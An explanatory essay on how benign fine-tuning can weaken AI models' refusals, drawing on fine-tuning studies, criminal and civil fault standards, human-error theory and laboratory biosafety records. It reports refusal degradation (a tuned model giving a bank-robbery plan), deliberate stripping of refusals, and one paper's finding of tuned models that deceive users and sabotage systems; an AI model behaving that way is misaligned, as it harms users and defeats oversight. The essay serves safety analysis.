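# Careless modification of AI models as a risk distinct from deliberate misuse

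## Safeguards, fine-tuning and laboratory containment

Careless modification of an AI model is a change to the model, or to the system around it, that weakens a safeguard without the person making the change intending that effect or checking for it. A safeguard is anything that makes a harmful outcome less likely, such as training a chat model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting who may use it. Deliberate misuse, by contrast, is using or altering a model in order to cause harm. The best-studied way that careless modification happens is through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task or style.

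A company might fine-tune a chat model to make it follow customers' instructions more closely. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with this kind of training, set up from the position of a provider who fine-tunes a model on a customer's harmless data. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta has published for anyone to use. Before fine-tuning, it refused in one line to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, it gave a numbered plan that began with researching the bank's security. The same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that looks just as harmless, left the refusal in place.

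The company is hypothetical, but real companies adapt models for equally ordinary purposes. According to Microsoft, CoStar Group fine-tuned a small model from the French developer Mistral to run the home search on Homes.com.

### How refusals get into a model, and what fine-tuning changes

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. This training sets the model's weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the numerical parameters that define its behaviour. The model learns to decline dangerous requests only in a later round of training, known as alignment.

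Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, named the two most common alignment techniques of the time. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with suitable answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers have since adopted a wider range of methods. Meta aligned Llama 3.1 with worked examples and a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, while Google trained Gemma 3 partly on the outputs of another model. Mistral has not described how it aligned Ministral-8B, according to Cao and colleagues, so a company that adapts that model cannot find out what its own training might disturb.

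Whichever training method is used, a model's refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else it can do, so later training can alter them.

Fine-tuning adjusts those weights again. Each training example consists of a system prompt s (the standing instructions), a user's message u and the desired answer a. In the formulation that Qi and colleagues give, the procedure looks for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

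Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where the sum runs over all the examples and p is the probability that the changed model gives to the desired answer. An answer with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and an answer with probability 0.1 adds about 2.30, so training pushes the desired answers towards certainty. If every example pairs a harmless request with a helpful answer, no term in the sum measures whether the model still refuses a harmful one. A change that fits the examples and erodes refusals scores exactly as well as a change that fits them equally closely and leaves refusals alone. That does not mean refusals must erode, as the GSM8K run shows. It means that ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect them.

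### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every weight in the model can move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices beside them. For an original matrix W₀ with k rows and d columns, the addition is the product of a matrix B with k rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and d columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. An input x then produces the output

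y = W₀x + BAx

as *BaLoRA* (2026) sets it out. Take a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 16,777,216 of its entries. LoRA at rank 16, the setting in the bank-robbery experiment, adjusts 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, which is less than 1% as many. The paper that introduced the method, *LoRA* (2021), put the saving for the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 at up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the memory.

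More people can modify a model when fine-tuning takes less computation. Cao and colleagues needed about half an hour on a single processor to fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model with LoRA and generate its test answers. Hugging Face's guide for developers, *LoRA Without Regret*, cites research in which well-configured LoRA matched the performance of full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation.

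Fine-tuning can weaken the safety training even when the original weights are frozen, because the model's behaviour depends on the original matrix and the addition together. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before, but every later training step can change its behaviour. After training, the developer can merge the product BA into the original matrix, which leaves a single set of weights with no visible sign of the addition. A developer who keeps the addition separate can remove it and recover the original model, but this helps only if they notice that something is wrong.

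The two methods also affect models differently, so a safety result for one is weak evidence about the other. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure. In the two models that Cao and colleagues trained both ways, full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did.

### Open weights and training on a provider's servers

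An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Once a developer publishes one, only the person who fine-tunes a copy is in a position to examine the result. Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the copies, and they add that well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident and that standard evaluations often fail to detect this.

The alternative is to fine-tune on a provider's servers. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer can use the new model but never holds its weights. The provider can therefore check the data before training and the model afterward. Microsoft screens the uploaded data and fails the job if harmful content exceeds a set severity, then tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a test of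 the finished model in 13 categories, including instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail in any one category.

For careless modification, testing the finished model matters far more than screening the training data for harmful content. A screen would pass an ordinary set of instructions and answers even if training on it damaged the model, but a test of the finished model could detect the damage whatever its cause.

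Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning run by a provider affects safety differently. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open-weight models on Alpaca and on Dolly, another public instruction set, and both models fulfilled more harmful requests after training on either one. When the researchers used the same datasets to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it fulfilled a smaller share of harmful requests than before. OpenAI's training log recorded an evaluation against its usage policies. The researchers took this as a sign of built-in guardrails, but they could not see which step had made the difference, and they tested only one model trained through a provider.

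OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI has barred new customers since 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Some customers may give up fine-tuning or move to another provider. Those who switch to downloaded weights will have no check on the result except their own.

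Safeguards on fine-tuning depend on who runs the training and who checks the model afterwards, not just on which model is chosen. CoStar's model came from Mistral, but the training ran on Microsoft's platform, where a provider could inspect both the data and the result.

### Measuring harmful compliance

To test whether a modification has weakened a model's refusals, researchers give the model the same set of harmful requests before and after the change and compare its harmful compliance, the share of requests for which it provides the help requested. Cao and colleagues used 288 requests from two public collections. A second language model classified each answer as a refusal, a deflection (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. Partial help counted as compliance even when it came with warnings.

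Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 2 of the 288 requests before fine-tuning, and the version that planned the bank robbery complied with 170:

- before: 2 ÷ 288 = 0.7%
- after: 170 ÷ 288 = 59.0%
- rise: 168 ÷ 288 = 58.3 percentage points

This was the worst of three runs on Alpaca. The other two, identical except for the random seed that controls chance elements of training, ended at 34.4% and 47.2%.

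The change in compliance matters as much as the final rate. Ministral-8B complied with 70 of the requests (24.3%) before fine-tuning and 81 (28.1%) after one run on medical exam questions. A tester who saw only the second figure might blame fine-tuning for a weakness that almost entirely predated it. The rise of 3.8 percentage points is well below the 10 points at which Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened.

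Different teams design each part of the test differently. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, had the model GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, and reported the share that received a 5. Fraser and colleagues used 440 requests and a judge model trained on human labels. A percentage from one test therefore can't be converted into a percentage from another. Chance also affects the results. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues recorded, training the same model on the same data gave a score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed. One of their fine-tuned models rebuked the user for a racist request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another.

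Judge models also make mistakes. Cao and colleagues compared two, which agreed on 98.7% of compliance labels after LoRA training but on 93.3% after full fine-tuning, and no human checked the labels. A compliant answer is not always harmful, either. One model in the experiments of Fraser and colleagues complied with a request for insults by making a bland remark about the economy. Harmful compliance is therefore best read as a measure of a model's willingness to answer harmful requests, and a change of a few points may be noise.

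A developer who never runs such a test is unlikely to notice the loss. OpenAI advises customers to hold back part of their dataset to check the tuned model's performance, and it also recommends separate safety evaluations. The separate evaluations matter because a test drawn from ordinary instructions contains no request that the model ought to refuse. Qi and colleagues imagined a chatbot for high-school students whose developer trusts the original alignment, takes no precautions and ends up serving harmful content to the pupils. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers probably do not know they are deploying a less safe model, though this is a judgement rather than a survey finding.

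### Laboratory containment

Microbiologists have worked for much longer with material that careful and well-meaning people can release by mistake. Their safeguards start from two scales, each running from 1 to 4. Risk groups rank pathogens by the danger they pose to individuals and communities, and biosafety levels rank the precautions a laboratory takes. At level 1, staff handle microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, on an open bench and with basic hygiene. Level 2 adds restricted access, and enclosed cabinets for work that may throw droplets into the air. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes the upper two levels. A level 3 laboratory is separated from other work areas by double doors and an airlock. Its air pressure is lower than that of its surroundings, so that air flows inwards, and it has fine filters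 to stop pathogens escaping. Level 4 can add full-body suits under positive pressure, treatment of liquid waste and backup air systems. The biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the pathogen's risk group, since growing a virus in quantity calls for more precautions than testing an inactivated sample.

Laboratory containment uses primary and secondary barriers. Primary barriers, such as the cabinet, gloves, mask and sealed centrifuge, stand between the pathogen and the worker. Secondary barriers are features of the building, such as the airlock, inward airflow and waste treatment, that protect everyone outside when a primary barrier fails.

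Laboratories also distinguish biosafety, which protects against accidental exposure or release, from biosecurity, which protects against theft and deliberate misuse. Biosecurity measures include inventories, access restrictions, audit trails and programmes to detect staff who might use a pathogen to cause harm. Some measures serve both purposes, such as a restricted door that keeps out untrained people as well as thieves, but others serve only one. For example, a freezer lock does not protect an authorised worker whose glove tears, and inward airflow does not stop someone from stealing a vial.

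The same division is useful for AI models because the word "safeguard" covers protection against both deliberate misuse and careless modification. A licence that forbids weapons work has no bearing on a company that is tuning a shopping assistant. A screen that rejects hateful or violent training data works against clumsier attackers but lets the Alpaca examples through. A test of the finished model works regardless of anyone's motives, but only if somebody runs it. One can therefore ask of any control whether it would still work if the person modifying the model meant no harm.

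Mistakes are hard to count in both laboratory work and AI development. Garbuglia and colleagues believe that laboratory accidents are underreported because no system makes reporting compulsory. Experiments on AI models can measure how often a training run weakens refusals, but not how often companies deploy the weakened model. The question is how often well-meaning people undermine safeguards, and whether the controls that developers and governments have built against malicious people also stop well-meaning ones.

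## Telling carelessness from recklessness and intent

People who mean no harm can still be at fault, to very different degrees. One engineer may never have heard that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, while another has read the warnings and deploys the model untested. Criminal law, civil law and the study of industrial accidents each have terms for this difference. It matters in practice for AI models because a warning might have stopped the first engineer but did not stop the second.

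### Four degrees of fault in criminal law

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. Section 2.02 defines four levels of fault. The table applies each to one result, the weakening of a model's refusals.

| Level | Test for a result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A developer trains a model on answered harmful requests so that it will stop refusing them |
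| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A developer wants only a livelier writing style, but repeats a training run that has destroyed refusals every time |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result | A developer reads that this kind of training often weakens refusals, and deploys the model untested |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but fails to perceive it | A developer assumes that harmless data cannot affect refusals |

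Recklessness and negligence involve the same kind of risk and differ in whether the person notices it. Both also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would act, so an everyday oversight is not criminal negligence. If a statute names no level of fault, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is a crime only where the legislature has expressly made it one.

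The risk has to be unjustifiable as well as substantial. In the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the rule, the Code's reporter gives the example of a surgeon performing an operation that is very likely to kill the patient. The surgeon is not reckless if the patient has no safer option. A team that adapts a model to translate emergency calls might likewise be justified in accepting some risk of damaging the model's refusals. That argument is much weaker if an easy test would have revealed the damage.

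Legal systems draw the line between carelessness and recklessness in different places. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes conscious negligence, a category some jurisdictions apply to a person who foresees a danger but trusts that it will not happen. A developer who read the warnings but felt sure their own data were too clean to cause trouble might be consciously negligent in one country and reckless in another. English and US law are also divided on whether failing to notice a risk is a guilty state of mind.

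### Reasonable care and the cost of a re-test

The civil standard is lower. A person who causes damage is negligent if they took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, even if the shortfall was not gross. Judge Learned Hand expressed this standard algebraically in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit appeal over a barge that sank in New York Harbor.

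In January 1944 a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster had to cast off a line between two rows of moored barges. They first readjusted the ropes that held the *Anna C* and five other barges to the pier until they were satisfied, then left. Almost at once the barges broke adrift. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

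Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept the attendant aboard. The owner's duty, in his analysis, depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

B < P × L

The court held that someone should have been aboard during working hours. It split the cost of the sinking equally between the barge's owner and the two companies whose men had readjusted the ropes.

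A safety re-test after fine-tuning does much the same job as the attendant. It cannot prevent the damage to the model, but it lets somebody notice in time. Cao and colleagues provide a figure for part of P. Of the 138 models they fine-tuned on harmless data, 84 ended with harmful compliance at least 10 percentage points higher than before. A weakened model causes no loss until someone gets harmful help from it, so P must also include the chance of that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance is 5% and the loss is $100,000:

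- P = (84 ÷ 138) × 0.05 = 0.0304
- P × L = about $3,040

The burden is modest. With the 288 harmful requests that Cao and colleagues used, testing a model before and after training takes 576 short answers, which other models can label. Most of the cost is staff time. If the test costs $1,000 in total, B is less than P × L and a reasonable developer runs it. But the test prevents harm only if the developer also repairs a model that fails. If a repair costs $2,000 and 61% of models need one, the expected burden rises to about $2,220, which is still below $3,040.

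Hand stressed that the answer depends on the circumstances, since a storm or a crowded harbour increases the danger. In seven of the chat models that Cao and colleagues tested, LoRA training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions weakened refusals in only 3 of 42 runs. At that rate, P × L falls to about $360, less than the cost of the test. If the model will serve schoolchildren and the loss would be $1 million, P × L is about $3,570 and the developer has a duty to run the test.

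These sums illustrate the reasoning but cannot settle a real case. The 61% comes from models and datasets that researchers chose for an experiment. Nobody has measured how often a weakened model leads to a loss, and some losses are hard to express in money. Hand introduced the algebra with the word "possibly", and he left open whether custom should decide when an attendant may be absent at night.

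AI developers may be moving towards re-testing as standard practice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to re-test the affected parts of a model whenever its training data or post-training methods change materially. The framework was written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

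Legal tests of fault are of limited help in preventing the next accident, because they do not explain why a person went wrong. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) divides unsafe acts into slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. The first three are errors, meaning planned actions that fail to achieve their goal. In a slip or lapse, the plan is sound but the person carries it out wrongly, through inattention (a slip) or forgetfulness (a lapse). In a mistake, the person follows the plan correctly but the plan is wrong. A violation is a departure, usually deliberate, from a rule or safe practice by someone who does not intend the bad consequences.

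All four can weaken an AI system's safeguards:

- Slip: an engineer means to deploy the tested version of a model and selects the untested file next to it.
- Lapse: an engineer switches off an output filter to trace a fault and forgets to switch it back on.
- Mistake: an engineer reasons that harmless examples cannot affect refusals, so no test is necessary.
- Violation: the company's release procedure requires a test, and the engineer skips it to meet a deadline.

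Mistakes are the most troublesome for fine-tuning because the training finishes, the model does its new job, and nothing appears to go wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's observation that mistakes can "pass unnoticed for long periods". Some mistakes come from applying a good rule where it does not hold. A developer who had seen Llama-3.1-8B still refuse harmful requests after training on school mathematics might conclude that mathematics data are safe. But Cao and colleagues found that the same dataset raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points.

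Better information can prevent many errors. Violations have more to do with motives and supervision, so reminding people of a rule they already know may achieve little. But a violation does not imply malice. At Chernobyl, as Reason recounts, the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another, but they did not set out to destroy the reactor. A violation may not even be reckless, because people sometimes break a rule without knowing what danger it guards against.

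Reason also distinguishes active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a system, from latent conditions, the weaknesses that lie dormant until a later event triggers them. He calls latent conditions "resident pathogens" and traces them to decisions by designers, builders, managers and writers of procedures. He compares a system's layers of defence to a stack of Swiss cheese slices whose holes open, close and move. An accident happens when holes in many layers line up.

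A model's weakened refusals are a latent condition in this sense. The model may answer customers' questions for months before someone asks it for help with a crime, and even then an output filter may block the answer. A fine-tuning platform whose standard report covers only task performance is another latent condition, because it leads one customer after another to make the same mistake. Reason argues that the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee, but that people can find and correct latent conditions before an accident. Re-testing a model's refusals is one way to do this.

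His approach is hard to reconcile with ranking individuals by degree of fault. He cites an estimate that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, and he warns that blaming one person can leave in place the conditions that provoked the error. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI development, where training and licensing are far looser than in aviation. Still, finding an engineer negligent does not correct the platform's report.

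### Intent to weaken and intent to harm

The word "intentional" can refer to the weakening of a safeguard or to the harm that follows. Someone may intend both, either or neither. The *Model Penal Code* offers a way to keep them apart, because a court applying it judges fault separately for each material element of an offence. A person can therefore act with purpose towards one element and only negligently towards another. If we treat the weakened safeguard and the eventual harm in the same way, two questions give four combinations:

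| | Did not mean to cause harm | Meant to cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Did not mean to weaken the safeguard** | Careless modification, if the person did not check for the effect | Deliberate misuse of a model as the person found it |
| **Meant to weaken the safeguard** | Non-malicious removal | Deliberate misuse after removing the safeguard |

Not all unintended harm from modifying a model is due to carelessness. A developer might run a sensible test in English and miss a weakness that appears only in Swahili. The modification was not careless, because the developer checked it, but its effect may be just as bad as if it had been.

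Careless developers also differ in whether they knew of the risk, although none of them wanted to weaken the model's refusals. A developer who had no idea that refusals might weaken is negligent if a reasonable developer would have known. One who knew and went ahead without checking is reckless.

The grid does not fit a developer who tests a fine-tuned model, sees that harmful compliance has risen from, say, 1% to 59%, and deploys it anyway because customers like it. This is no longer careless modification, because the developer checked, but the developer never aimed to weaken the refusals. In criminal law terms, the developer acts with knowledge. It makes sense to treat the deployment like non-malicious removal, because the developer has chosen to offer a model without the safeguard.

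### Four hard cases

A hobbyist gets annoyed when a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, and strips out its refusals. The removal is non-malicious, but the hobbyist may still have been careless about what might follow, because removing every refusal to fix a few silly ones also removes those that nobody objected to. Using the modified model alone at home creates little risk, but publishing it creates more because, as Tse and colleagues point out, people who could not strip a model themselves can download and run one that someone else has stripped.

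*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a more alarming version of this case, in which a hypothetical defence ministry fine-tunes a model to avoid excessive refusals and ends up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. The ministry would have reduced refusals on purpose and damaged the model's honesty by accident, so one training run would fall into two cells of the grid. This outcome looks far from certain. In the paper's experiments, which included training on insecure computer code, only 2 of 12 open models consistently developed broad misbehaviour of this kind.

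A firm that has read the warnings but skips the re-test is modifying its model carelessly, because it neither sought the damage nor checked for it. The firm's awareness of the risk also makes this reckless. A prosecutor might try to show knowledge as well. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. The rule could apply here because the model's refusals have already weakened by the time it is deployed. A 61% chance may not be high enough. But Cao and colleagues found weakened refusals in all 18 of the models they fully fine-tuned on general instructions or coding tasks, and a firm that knew this and used the same method could hardly claim to be uncertain. If the firm sincerely believed its own model was unaffected, it would not count as knowing, though it might still have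 been reckless or negligent in forming that belief.

The third case is a merged model, made by combining the weights of several fine-tuned models. The person who downloads it may not know which models were combined. Someone who only chats with it has modified nothing, but a company that puts it into a product in place of a tested model has changed the system its users interact with and ought to check the effect. The company cannot measure how much the refusals have weakened, because it has no earlier version for comparison. It can still measure how often the model complies with harmful requests and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

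The people who caused the weakness in a merged model may have done so several steps earlier and be impossible to trace. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide harms from AI, includes a category called "diffusion of responsibility" for technology that no single group is accountable for creating. The company that deploys a merged model may be the only party anyone can identify.

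Finally, a malicious user may discover that a company's chatbot has lost its refusals and use it to plan a fraud. The harm then has two causes of different kinds, the user's deliberate misuse and the company's careless modification. Several parties shared responsibility for the sinking of the *Anna C*, but all of them had merely been careless. In its opinion on that sinking, the Second Circuit mentioned an earlier case in which boys had maliciously untied a boat with no watchman aboard, and the judge had cleared the boat of liability.

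A developer would find that defence harder to use. Refusals exist largely to stop people who ask for harmful help, so a developer should expect such requests. The developer's omission is just as careless when the user is malicious, whatever a court would decide about liability.

### Intent in AI risk classifications

Someone recording that fraud in a list of AI risks would probably file it under misuse and could leave out the company's part in it. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and coded them by cause, timing and intent. Each coded risk received exactly one code for intent, with 35% classed as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These percentages reflect what writers on AI risk discuss, not how often each kind of harm occurs.

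Their definition also merges the two questions in the grid. A risk is intentional if it results from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. The hobbyist expects the refusals to disappear but doesn't expect anyone to be harmed, so the classification depends on which outcome whoever classifies the risk considers.

Critch and Russell separate what a technology's creators expected from what they intended. Their decision tree has one branch for technology whose creators expected no major impact, with a laboratory leak as an example, and another for technology that turned out worse than its creators expected. Creators who anticipate harm and allow it as a side effect of seeking profit or influence fall under "willful indifference", and intended harm has separate branches. Most careless modifications would belong on the branches for unexpected harm,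 while the firm that ignored the warnings comes closer to willful indifference. However, the tree is about a technology's creators, and when one company builds a model and another fine-tunes it, the two may belong on different branches.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) does not treat carelessness as a separate cause of risk. It divides the causes into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing the wrong goals) and systemic effects on society, and includes accidents and corporate indifference only as "amplifiers" that make the other risks worse. Tse and colleagues, by contrast, list the unintended degradation of safety mechanisms as an accident risk, separate from misuse.

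Incident records do not reliably distinguish carelessness from recklessness or intent. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and labelled each by type of risk, who suffered, where the harm arose and which organisation provided or deployed the system. Some types of risk, such as fraud, imply intent, but no label records whether the organisation had been careless.

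How people classify a risk can influence which precautions they consider. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, pairs each kind of intent with suitable measures. For intentional risks he lists six:

- checking customers' identities
- detecting and disrupting malicious use
- strengthening the security of models
- strengthening cybersecurity
- building a documented case that safeguards withstand misuse
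- governing AI as a technology with both civilian and military uses

He lists two for unintentional risks: better accountability and analysis of what caused past failures. The lists are one author's selection, so their lengths are weak evidence of how much either kind of risk matters. But failure analysis begins after an incident, and accountability works only indirectly, by giving developers a reason to take care. Neither alone would reveal a weakened model before deployment.

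Participants in the Columbia Convening, a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners in San Francisco, complained of a similar imbalance in the debate over open models. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that the debate concentrates on builders and users with bad intentions. They argue that it often overlooks casual abuse, unsuitable deployments and well-intentioned developers, and that these account for many of today's most pressing AI risks.

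The complaint about the debate is easier to support than the claim about the risks. To support the claim about the risks, François and colleagues cite a review that found gaps in how researchers evaluate ethical and social risks, but this finding doesn't show how much harm each cause produces. The organisers, Mozilla and Columbia University, had also campaigned for openness as an aid to safety. Even so, the classifications by Grey and Segerie and by Chin suggest that the neglect is real and extends beyond the debate on openness.

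### Judging conduct when intent is hidden

Any scheme based on intent is difficult to apply because outsiders can rarely observe intent. François and colleagues note that a user's intentions are often hard to discern and may change over time. The same is true of developers. A model whose refusals someone deliberately removed may answer a set of test requests just as a carelessly weakened one does, and its publisher can claim that the change was either deliberate or careless.

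Calling modifications negligent might also discourage open research. People who publish modified models let others inspect them, reproduce results and find flaws. A student who fears that strangers will call an experiment negligent may keep the model private, or avoid testing it because a bad result would show that the student knew of the risk. The fear is reasonable because hindsight affects how people judge care. When anaesthetists reviewed written cases, they rated identical care as adequate if the outcome was neutral and substandard if it was bad.

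Judging negligence by conduct answers part of this objection. An assessor can ask what the developer changed, what warnings were available, whether the developer tested the result and what they told the people who would use it, all without knowing what the developer was thinking. Judging the developer by what was known at the time of the change also limits the effect of hindsight. A developer who fine-tuned a model in 2022, before Qi and colleagues reported that harmless data could weaken refusals, had much less reason to test the result than one who fine-tunes a model today.

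A developer's conduct is weaker evidence of recklessness or intent than of carelessness. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, which an investigator would have to infer from evidence such as an email discussing it or a release checklist with the safety test crossed out. Intent is even harder to prove if the developer left no record.

A conduct test still deters researchers if they cannot tell in advance how much care is enough. A published minimum, such as testing the model on a standard set of harmful requests and reporting the result, would be clearer than the word "reasonable". The minimum could vary with the likely harm, as the required care does in Hand's formula. For a small experimental model with few users, it might be enough to state on the download page that nobody has tested its refusals.

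## What laboratory accident records show

Laboratory records distinguish accidents from deliberate acts better than AI incident databases do, because some governments require laboratories to report thefts of dangerous pathogens separately from spills, infections and missing samples. The records also go back far enough to include rare disasters as well as everyday mishaps.

### Select agents in the United States

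The Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with pathogens and toxins that could severely harm people, animals or crops, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had permission to handle these "select agents". Anyone who discovers a theft, loss or release must report it immediately. A loss means a laboratory cannot account for a select agent, and a release means a worker came into contact with one or it got past the primary barriers. A needle-stick or a spill beside a safety cabinet therefore counts as a release even if nothing leaves the room.

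In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release. None of the releases made anyone ill. One of the nine lost items was found, and the other eight cases resulted from poor record-keeping, such as using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. These figures date from September 2025. A later summary from the programme, for 2025, covers the speed of its inspection reports, not accidents.

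Registered organisations sent in 83 of the 273 release reports and arranged health checks or treatment for 69 people:

- 83 ÷ 230 = 0.36 release reports per organisation, or about one every three years
- 69 ÷ 8,902 = 0.8% of approved people

The percentage is approximate, because the programme does not state whether all 69 were on the approved list.

The other 190 reports came from unregistered laboratories, such as those that test patient samples. These laboratories do not set out to work with select agents. A hospital technician might grow bacteria from a patient's blood on an open bench, with ordinary precautions, and learn only later that the sample contained *Brucella*, which causes a feverish illness that people usually catch from livestock. The programme lists this kind of bench work among the typical causes of a release, though it does not report how many of the 190 began that way.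 Once staff identify a select agent, the laboratory must register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered organisation.

Unregistered laboratories arranged health follow-up for 876 people, an average of 4.6 per report, compared with 0.8 at registered organisations. The gap may arise because colleagues keep working around an open bench until someone recognises the danger. Regulation by permit has limited reach because registration, routine inspections and staff screening apply to organisations that know they hold a select agent, and 70% of the release reports came from elsewhere.

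### Root causes in Canada

Canada's system extends to more ordinary pathogens. Laboratories need a licence to work with anything in risk group 2 or above, and licence holders must report incidents. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 928 events that laboratories reported from 2016 to 2022. Officials ruled out 101 after investigation. That left 361 incidents in which someone came into contact with a pathogen or toxin, 355 in which nobody did, and 111 other notices, such as planned building work that might affect containment.

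The 361 exposure incidents involved 781 people, 28 of whom had a confirmed infection, a suspected one or antibodies that pointed to one. The other 753 did not become infected. In most of the incidents without an exposure, a laboratory found that it possessed or had produced something it had no licence to work with. The only report of theft, in 2019, came after a student threatened to steal a pathogen, and officials established that nothing had been stolen.

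After an exposure, the laboratory investigates and names one or more root causes. Across the 361 incidents, laboratories named 863:

| Root cause | Times cited | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard operating procedures | 211 | 24% |
| Human factors | 183 | 21% |
| Equipment | 114 | 13% |
| Management and oversight | 96 | 11% |
| Training | 91 | 11% |
| Communication | 89 | 10% |
| Other | 79 | 9% |

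A problem with procedures can mean that no written procedure existed, that staff followed one that was wrong for the task, or that they failed to follow a good one. "Human factors" also covers both slips or lapses of concentration and deliberate corner-cutting, so the figures don't separate honest errors from violations. Causes outside the individual worker, namely equipment, management, training and communication, together account for 45% of the citations.

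Human factors rose from about 10% of citations at the start of the period to about 25% in later years. The largest rise came in 2018, and in March of that year the agency added questions to the form that gave examples of human factors, so laboratory staff had not necessarily become more careless. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) report in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* that laboratories cited human factors in 44 of 71 exposure incidents in 2024, or 62%. That percentage is much higher partly because it is a share of incidents rather than of citations.

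### Published infections and escapes

Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, so a worldwide picture has to come from published reports. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and online reports and found 309 infections with 51 pathogens, and eight deaths. More than three-quarters of the infections occurred in North America, which may reflect better reporting there. The researchers attributed 69.3% to procedural errors, 7.4% to needle-sticks and 7.1% to spills.

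The 69.3% has become a standard figure for human error in laboratories, but it rests on a broad category and a few large outbreaks. Blacksell and colleagues counted poor training, unsuitable protective equipment, sniffing a culture dish and even a suspected breach of procedure as procedural errors. Of the roughly 214 infections in this category, 150 involved a single bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium. One outbreak of it, among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical laboratories across 38 US states, accounts for 109 cases. Leaving out *Salmonella* Typhimurium altogether reduces the share considerably:

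(214 − 150) ÷ (309 − 154) = 64 ÷ 155 = 41%

Bang, Oh and colleagues (2022) drew a very different conclusion from similar material. In *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development*, they found reports of 338 infections from 2011 to 2020 and classed the incident behind 84% of them as unknown. *Salmonella* caused 164 of those infections. The two teams may have classified the same outbreaks differently, with one inferring poor hygiene where the other recorded the incident as unknown.

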